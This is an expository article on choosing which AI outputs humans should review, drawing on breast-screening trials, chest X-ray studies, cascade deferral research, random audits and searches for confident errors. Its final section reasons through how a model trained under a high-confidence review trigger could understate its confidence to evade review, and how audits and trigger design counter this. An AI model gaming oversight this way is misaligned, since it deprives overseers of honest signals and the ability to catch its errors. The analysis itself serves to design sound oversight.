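Finding more cancers does not prove that the confident "normal" verdicts were safe. In Germany, more than half of the increase came from very early cancers that had not spread into surrounding tissue, some of which might never have done harm. A better test is to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening round. These include the cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

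*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports MASAI's results after two years. The AI group had 82 interval cancers (1.55 per 1,000 women) and the standard group had 93 (1.76 per 1,000). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from a 35 percent decrease to an 18 percent increase, so the method narrowly passed. An 18 percent increase would have meant about 17 more interval cancers. AI-supported screening also detected a larger share of all cancers, 80.5 percent compared with 73.8 percent, and the two methods correctly cleared healthy women at the same rate.

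However, MASAI both introduced the software's marks and removed the second reader. The marks may have helped radiologists find enough extra cancers to make up for any that the second reader would have caught. The trial shows that the two changes together did no measurable harm, but a separate comparison would be needed to show that removing the second reader was harmless.

### What another look would have found

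Confident "normal" verdicts are sometimes wrong, but reading the same image again may not reveal the mistake. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* covers a sample of examinations chosen to include many cancers (1,254). The software gave 26 of these cancers its lowest risk score. Screening had found only three of the 26, and the other 23 were interval cancers. Two radiologists had already read each examination, so the review that a high-confidence trigger would require had taken place and mostly failed to find these cancers.

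Many interval cancers show no visible signs on earlier mammograms. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) asked radiologists to re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Even in hindsight, the radiologists found visible signs in only 37. Some of the other cancers had probably grown after the screening, and finding any already present would have required a different test, such as an MRI scan. Similarly, when a coding agent's patch looks correct on reading, a reviewer may need a held-out test to find the error.

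### Why less review was safe here

These trials are the strongest evidence against treating an AI system's confidence in an output as a reason to review it. In breast screening, radiologists' time was better spent on uncertain cases and on confident alarms that contradicted a person's judgement. This may not hold elsewhere, because it depends on conditions that many AI systems do not meet.

In Leibig and colleagues' tests, the software performed better when it was confident, with an AUROC of 0.98 on those examinations compared with about 0.95 on all of them. The coding agents' confidence in their SWE-bench Pro patches was not informative, so an overseer could not have used it to decide which patches were safe to skip.

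Screening programmes can also check whether their confident results were right, because they invite the same women back and record the cancers that appear between screenings, known as interval cancers. Few users of language models follow up accepted answers so thoroughly. Even with good records, the checks have to continue after each software update. In the Norwegian version study, a newer model gave the top score to 93.5 percent of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1 percent, but the share of interval cancers with that score stayed at about 45 percent, so the update mainly improved the software on cancers that radiologists were already finding.

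The mammography trials provide evidence about high-confidence triggers but not about high-score triggers, because a mammogram, unlike an AI agent, cannot change its behaviour to get a better score. In MASAI, a radiologist still looked at every examination, so the trial is stronger evidence for reducing review than for abolishing it.

#### Normal chest X-rays

The next step is to let software report chest X-rays it confidently classes as normal, with no radiologist involved. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers this for the United Kingdom, where a shortage of radiologists delays reports. It supports cautious adoption, but points out that "normal" is hard to define and that nobody has settled who is accountable for errors. A chest X-ray can show many diseases, and most patients have no scheduled repeat X-ray that would reveal a missed finding,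 so hospitals would have to monitor such systems deliberately.

Disagreements between AI and radiologists can be quick to check. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software compared 25,104 chest X-rays with radiologists' reports and found a discrepancy in 5,289. Another radiologist reviewed all of these in under five hours and found 47 X-rays with a relevant finding that the report had left out. But this was an audit of radiologists, and nobody rechecked the X-rays where the software and the report agreed.

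To audit an autonomous system, radiologists would have to read a random sample of the X-rays it had cleared. If one cleared X-ray in 1,000 showed something serious, they would need to read about 3,000 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If they missed 30 percent of these rare findings, as people did in the baggage experiment, they would need to read about 4,300.

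## Comparing review rules by what they catch and what they cost

An overseer who can review only some of a model's outputs has to choose which ones. Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 2,000 are wrong. It gives 8,800 outputs a confidence of at least 0.9, and these include 1,380 of the errors. Liu and colleagues measured these proportions, 88 percent of outputs and 69 percent of errors, for GPT-6-sol as a judge of hallucinations. The 20 percent error rate is an assumption, though their published results imply a rate of about 18 percent.

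The low-confidence band then has 620 errors in 1,200 outputs (52 percent), while the high-confidence band has 1,380 errors in 8,800 outputs (16 percent).

### What 1,200 reviews would find

Suppose the overseer can do 1,200 reviews, just enough to cover the whole low-confidence band. Assume for now that the reviewer catches every error and that, within each band, confidence doesn't help predict where the errors are.

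Two of the rules below need an extra signal. One uses a second model that disagrees with 55 percent of the wrong outputs and 13 percent of the right ones, which is roughly what Liu and colleagues' results imply for a cheap decision model from Perplexity checking GPT-6-sol. The other uses a held-out test that fails 60 percent of wrong outputs and 5 percent of right ones, as in the earlier coding example.

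| Rule for choosing 1,200 outputs | Errors found | Share of reviews that find an error |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence first | 620 | 52% |
| Highest confidence first | 188 | 16% |
| Random | 240 | 20% |
| Second model disagrees | 617 | 51% |
| Held-out test fails | 900 | 75% |
| Mixture: 900 from the low band, 300 at random from the high band | 512 | 43% |

Reviewing the most confident outputs first is the worst rule here, worse even than picking at random. Reviewing the least confident first finds 3.3 times as many errors as random picking for the same number of reviews. But once the low-confidence outputs have been reviewed, 1,380 errors remain, or 69 percent of the total, and confidence no longer helps to find them. To find 90 percent of the errors, the overseer would have to review about 8,700 of the 10,000 outputs.

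Some models make a much smaller share of their errors at high confidence than others do. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested models on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers. The decision model JEV made only 21 percent of its errors at a confidence of 0.9 or above, compared with 41 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 53 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An overseer who reviewed JEV's least confident 23 percent of judgments would have seen nearly four-fifths of its errors.

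Reviewing outputs on which a second model disagrees finds about as many errors per review as reviewing low-confidence outputs, but it can catch more errors in total. The second model flags 2,140 outputs, including 1,100 of the errors. Running it costs almost nothing, since Perplexity's model judged all 9,852 of Liu and colleagues' items for about 21 cents. Its usefulness varies by task. By their figures, it disagreed with about four-fifths of GPT-6-sol's errors about whether a text matched its source, but with fewer than a third of GPT-6-sol's errors about whether a text contradicted itself.

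High confidence and disagreement between models can also be combined as a trigger. If the second model is equally good at spotting errors in both bands, it flags 1,724 confident outputs, of which 44 percent are wrong. Reviewing these is then nearly as worthwhile as reviewing doubtful outputs. This is the best case for a high-confidence trigger in the example, and it resembles the mammography alert that appeared only when the software and the radiologist disagreed.

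It may be too optimistic about the most confident outputs. JEV gave 2,332 judgments a confidence of 1, and the benchmark marked about 51 of them wrong. GPT-6 Astra and JEV were right or wrong together on all but two of the 2,332, so comparing them would have found at most two of the 51 errors. Some of those errors were probably faults in the answer key. A person checked 26 answers from one benchmark that both models had apparently misjudged, and in 24 cases the evidence did not support the benchmark's label.

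### Changing the harm and the reviewer

A review at the earlier price of 20 dollars is worthwhile if the chance of an error, times the chance that the reviewer catches it, times the harm the error would do, is more than 20 dollars. The table shows how much harm an error must do for reviewing each band to be worthwhile.

| Errors the reviewer catches | Low-confidence band | High-confidence band |
|---|---|---|
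| 100% | $39 | $128 |
| 90% | $43 | $142 |
| 70% | $55 | $182 |
| 50% | $77 | $255 |
| 30% | $129 | $425 |

If each error costs 100 dollars, reviewing the high band costs more than it saves, even with a perfect reviewer. Reviewing only the low band costs 162,000 dollars in reviews and remaining errors, while reviewing everything costs 200,000, the same as reviewing nothing. If each error costs 500 dollars, a perfect reviewer should check every output.

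Reviewers probably catch a smaller share of errors in the high-confidence band than in the low one, because they miss more errors when errors are rare and when the answer sounds sure. If a reviewer catches 90 percent of errors in the low band but only half in the high band, reviewing only the low band is best when the harm from an error is between 43 and 255 dollars. An overseer who wants to extend review to confident outputs may therefore gain more from improving the reviewer's tools than from changing the trigger.

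Reviewing the most confident outputs first can be the better rule if confident errors do more harm. With a perfect reviewer, a confident error would have to do more than 3.3 times as much harm as a less confident one. With the less capable reviewer just described, it would have to do about six times as much. The overseer would need some evidence of such a difference to justify the rule.

### When ranking by confidence is best

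A general answer comes from research on cascades, in which a cheap model answers first and passes some cases to a better one. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove that the best rule passes a case on when

(chance that the second model is right) − (chance that the first model is right) > c

where c is the cost of consulting the second model, measured in the same units as an error. This extends Mozannar and Sontag's rule, which left out the cost. A human reviewer can take the place of the second model.

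The rule depends on how much the second opinion would add. Ranking cases by the first model's chance of being wrong is therefore optimal when it gives the same order as ranking them by this gain. The simplest example is a reviewer who is equally reliable on every case, since the gain then rises exactly as the first model's accuracy falls. The confidence score must also rank outputs correctly by their chance of being right, which earlier sections showed it sometimes does not.

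The ranking fails when a reviewer can improve a confident output more than a doubtful one. In the earlier example, the expert could improve on a 95 percent chance of being right but not on a 60 percent chance.

Jitkrittum and colleagues demonstrate three ways in which ranking by confidence fails, using image classifiers:

- **A specialist reviewer.** They paired a general classifier with a second model trained mainly on dogs. Ranking by confidence sent the second model doubtful pictures of other things, which it classified badly. A rule that considered both models' confidence sent it mostly dogs and did better.
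- **Unreliable answers.** They gave random labels to the training pictures in up to 25 of 100 categories. The first model was doubtful about these categories, but the second model could do no better, so consulting it was a waste.
- **A change in the data.** They trained both models on many examples of some categories and few of the others, then tested them on equal numbers. The larger model coped better with the rare categories, and the smaller model's confidence was a poor guide to where it needed help.

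Where both models were good at a wide range of tasks, confidence worked about as well as any other review rule. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, for example, the gate used a confidence threshold of 0.9. On the 3,744 judgments at or above it, JEV was right 94.7 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 94.4 percent, so sending these to the more expensive model would not have improved accuracy. On the other 1,106, JEV was right 67.7 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 75.0 percent.

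Liu and colleagues found that passing the best decision model's least confident verdicts to weaker models improved accuracy by 1.9 to 3.3 points on three kinds of hallucination. But for texts that contradict themselves, the best cascade they tested never passed a verdict to a second model, because the models mostly made the same mistakes.

Confidence is also a poor trigger for review when a model lacks a fact and has no sign that it is missing. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tests models on questions whose words can have a special local meaning, as they often do in contracts. Without the definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash's stated confidence and the disagreement among ten of its repeated answers each had an AUROC of about 0.62. For common words with a new meaning, stated confidence scored 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Once JEV had the definition, its confidence flagged the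 remaining errors well. An overseer in this position should supply the missing definitions before trying any other trigger.

As a remedy, Jitkrittum and colleagues propose training a small model to predict where the second opinion will help. This worked better than using confidence in all three problem settings, but in another test the model fitted its training cases too closely and did badly on new ones. It also needs past cases with known answers, including confident cases, which a rule that reviews only uncertain cases never supplies.

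### Random audits of accepted outputs

An overseer can directly estimate how often accepted outputs are wrong by checking a random sample of them. Every accepted output must have a known chance of selection. If staff instead choose outputs that look odd, they may find more errors, but the overseer can't use those findings to calculate the error rate for all accepted outputs.

To estimate an error rate p to within a margin m, 95 times out of 100, the overseer needs about

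n = 3.84 × p(1 − p) / m²

reviews. For the high band, where p is about 0.16, a margin of 5 percentage points takes about 200 reviews, 3 points takes about 560 and 2 points takes about 1,270. The size of the band hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

The mixture in the first table used 300 reviews for such an audit. It should find about 47 errors, giving a 95 percent interval of roughly 12 to 20 percent for the high band's error rate. At 100 dollars an error, reviewing the high band pays only if more than 20 percent of it is wrong, so the audit is just large enough to support leaving the rest unreviewed. The overseer misses 108 errors that would have been caught by using those reviews on the low band. That seems worthwhile, because without the audit nobody would know that the high band contains 1,380 errors rather than 100.

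With a much better model, the overseer may aim to show that confident errors are rare. If 299 randomly chosen outputs contain no errors, the overseer can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent. Allowing for one error raises the required sample to 473.

These calculations are correct only if the reviewer notices every error. A reviewer who misses 30 percent of errors would put the high band's error rate at 11 percent instead of 16. Whoever runs the review can measure the miss rate by planting errors, then divide 11 percent by 0.7, the share caught, to recover the true error rate.

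#### Why uncertainty is a poor guide for audits

An audit that concentrates on doubtful outputs can still give an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate if it weights each result by the inverse of its chance of selection. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) uses this idea to get more precise estimates from fewer checks. But an output with a 1 in 100 chance of selection counts as a hundred outputs when it is selected, so if it is a confident error, it distorts the estimate badly.

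Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, show this happening with survey data on approval of a presidential candidate. When they trained the prediction model on too little data, sampling by its uncertainty gave less precise estimates than sampling at random. Their method estimates how good the uncertainty scores are and moves towards random sampling when the scores are poor.

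Other tests have favoured a large random component. In *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, Sfyraki and Wang (2026) compared purely random sampling with an even mixture of random and uncertainty-led sampling on three real datasets and a synthetic one. Purely random sampling gave comparable and often narrower intervals. In a simulation in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026), the best mixture typically put a weight of 0.75 on random sampling and 0.25 on uncertainty.

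With 1,200 reviews, an overseer can estimate the overall error rate of the 10,000 outputs most precisely by reviewing about 190 from the low band and 1,010 from the high band. That is almost the same as a purely random sample, which would take 144 and 1,056. An overseer who wants to find errors should review the low band, but one who wants to know the error rate should use most of the reviews on the high band, so no single ranking serves both purposes.

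### Searching for confident errors

Random audits are slow at finding rare errors. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost give the example of a classifier that looks for web pages with hate speech and misses 5 percent of them. If one page in a thousand contains hate speech, a reviewer would have to inspect about 20,000 random pages to find one miss.

They paid people to find the misses instead. Workers received a small fee for submitting web addresses and up to 50 cents for each page the classifier got wrong, with larger payments for more confident errors. The first version worked badly. Workers had to wait for a verdict, many submitted random addresses and insisted that the classifier was wrong, and most found it easier to submit harmless pages it had flagged than harmful ones it had missed. Instant feedback and separate tasks for misses and false alarms helped.

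In the final version, the hate-speech classifier had mislabeled 27 percent of the pages that paid workers submitted, compared with 9 percent of pages sampled evenly across confidence levels. For an adult-content classifier, the figures were 25 and 16 percent. About a quarter of the errors workers found were pages the classifier had labeled harmless with 100 percent confidence. The errors followed patterns that a new model could learn, so they were not just isolated mistakes. These percentages reflect what paid workers can find and don't measure how often the classifier fails on ordinary pages.

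Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, automated the search. Their method has two steps:

1. Divide the confident outputs into groups whose members have similar features and similar confidence.
2. Check one output from each group, then keep choosing groups, favouring those that have produced many errors so far and those with few checks.

One test of the method used a classifier that had learned to distinguish cats from dogs using pictures of black dogs and of cats that were not black. The classifier confidently labeled white dogs as cats. The search soon focused on groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs and mostly skipped white cats. When it could check a fifth of the confident outputs, it did better than random selection and than starting with the least confident. The method assumes that confident errors cluster and that the available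 features can separate the clusters. If errors are scattered at random, it can do no better than a random audit.

Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, object that such a search gets the same reward for finding a near-copy of a known error as for finding a new kind. In their tests, the ideal version of that search began with five very similar pictures, mostly of tabby cats near a cage. They propose rewarding the discovery of errors spread across the whole range of inputs. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* brings people back into the search. It derives simple rules that approximate when the model is confident, then challenges workers with each one.

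#### Counting only the unexpected errors

In *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, Maurer and Bennette (2018) raise the more basic objection that even a calibrated model makes some confident errors. They therefore look only for errors beyond the number that the model's confidence predicts. Their standardized discovery ratio is the number of errors found divided by the number predicted, and it should be 1 for a calibrated model.

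Suppose the model's confidence averages 97 percent in the high band of the example and 75 percent in the low band. If those figures were accurate, an audit of 300 high-band outputs would find 9 errors, but it finds about 47, or 5.2 times as many. An audit of 300 low-band outputs would find 75, but it finds 155, or 2.1 times as many. The high-band outputs are much safer, even though the model understates their error rate by a larger factor. An overseer should therefore use the error rates of 16 and 52 percent to choose what to review, and the ratios to correct the confidence scale.

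Maurer and Bennette also found that Bansal and Weld's search did worse, by its own measure of success, than checking the least confident outputs above the cut-off of 0.65. In two of their four datasets, overconfidence was worst just above that cut-off, and checking the least confident outputs first worked about as well as any search for overconfidence. In the other two, it was worst at higher confidence, and Maurer and Bennette's method, which rewards confident errors most, usually did better. On the cat and dog pictures, its typical ratio was 1.6 times that of starting with the least confident outputs. Nobody knows beforehand which kind of dataset they have, so a small random audit across the whole confidence range is a sensible first step.

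### Alarms for results that vary too little

Factories have long used alarms that can go off when results look too good. Staff plot a measurement from each batch on a control chart, which marks the usual average and limits three standard deviations above and below it. They investigate any point outside the limits. Another common rule raises an alarm when fifteen points in a row fall within one standard deviation of the average. In a stable process, each point has a 68 percent chance of falling that close, so any given fifteen in a row would all do so only about once in 300 times.

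Such a run may mean that the process has become steadier and the old limits are out of date. It may also mean that each sample mixes output from several machines in a way that hides their differences, or that an inspector is writing down the expected number without measuring. Staff investigate the measurement as well as the process, and a high-score trigger requires an AI overseer to do the same.

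An overseer could chart the weekly audits in the same way. If the usual error rate among confident outputs is 16 percent, a sample of 100 should contain about 16 errors, with control limits near 5 and 27. A week with only two errors would raise an alarm, even though that is an excellent result. The model may have improved, the tasks may have become easier, or the reviewers may have stopped looking closely. Slipping a few known errors into the next sample would test whether the reviewers are still catching them.

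An alarm for unusually few errors stops working when errors are rare. At an error rate of 1 percent, a sample of 100 will often contain no errors, so no result is low enough to be suspicious. A sample would need more than about 890 items before zero errors fell below the alarm's lower limit. Similarly, a perfect test score stops being a useful warning when honest systems nearly always pass.

### If the model learns to avoid the trigger

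A high-confidence trigger could make stated confidence less reliable by rewarding the model for understating it. Suppose reviewers check every output with a stated confidence of 0.95 or more, and training gives a reward of 1 unless a reviewer finds an error, and 0 if one does. If an output has a 96 percent chance of being right and the model reports that honestly, the average reward is 0.96. If the model reports 0.94, nobody reviews the output and the reward is 1. The gain from understating equals the chance of an error, so among the outputs that should trigger review, the incentive to understate is strongest for those most likely to be wrong.

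An uncertainty trigger creates the opposite incentive, to overstate confidence. Using both triggers would push a model's reports towards the middle of the scale, where an overseer would learn very little from them. So far this objection rests on reasoning about incentives rather than an experiment, but it deserves an answer because training already shapes how models express confidence.

**Random audits** can reveal that a model is understating its confidence. If it reports 0.94 for outputs that are really 99 percent reliable, an audit of 300 of them will find about three errors instead of the expected 18. Many reports just below the cut-off would be another sign. But auditing a tenth of the outputs below the cut-off reduces the gain from evading review by only a tenth. To remove that gain, training would have to multiply the penalty for errors found in those audits by ten, so that the average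 penalty matches that for outputs that are always reviewed. The same weighting corrects an uneven audit, and it has the same drawback here, because a few heavy penalties would make training erratic. It also works only if reviewers are equally good at catching errors in both groups.

**A proper scoring rule**, such as Hathidara's reward for agents, gives the highest average reward for an honest report, but small lies reduce it only slightly. Reporting c when the true chance is p lowers the reward by (c − p)² on average. A model that reports 0.94 instead of 0.96 loses 0.0004 and gains 0.04 by avoiding review, so honesty would earn more only if the scoring rule had over a hundred times the weight of the other reward. For a true chance of 0.99, a weight just above four would be enough. The rule therefore protects least where the true confidence is just above the cut-off. Choosing the cut-off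 at random for each output would help, because the model could no longer be sure of avoiding review by reporting just below it. Scoring also requires knowing which outputs were right, so it depends on audits too. Used alone, the rule gives full marks to a model that fails on purpose and predicts the failure.

**Keeping the trigger out of the reward** is the simplest way to avoid teaching a model to understate its confidence. If neither the decision to review nor the result of the review affects training, training gives the model no incentive to lower its stated confidence. But reviewers' corrections are valuable training data, and a developer who discards them loses part of the reviews' value. Developers can also restore the incentive by accident. If they train several versions of a model and release the one that needs the fewest reviews, they may be selecting the version that understates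 its confidence most.

A review trigger is harder for a model to avoid when it doesn't depend on a number the model supplies. A model can lower its stated confidence by changing a single word. But to avoid a trigger based on past error rates for the same kind of task, it would have to make fewer errors or make the task look like a different kind. A trigger based on disagreement with a second model is also hard to avoid, unless the first model learns to make the same mistakes as the second.
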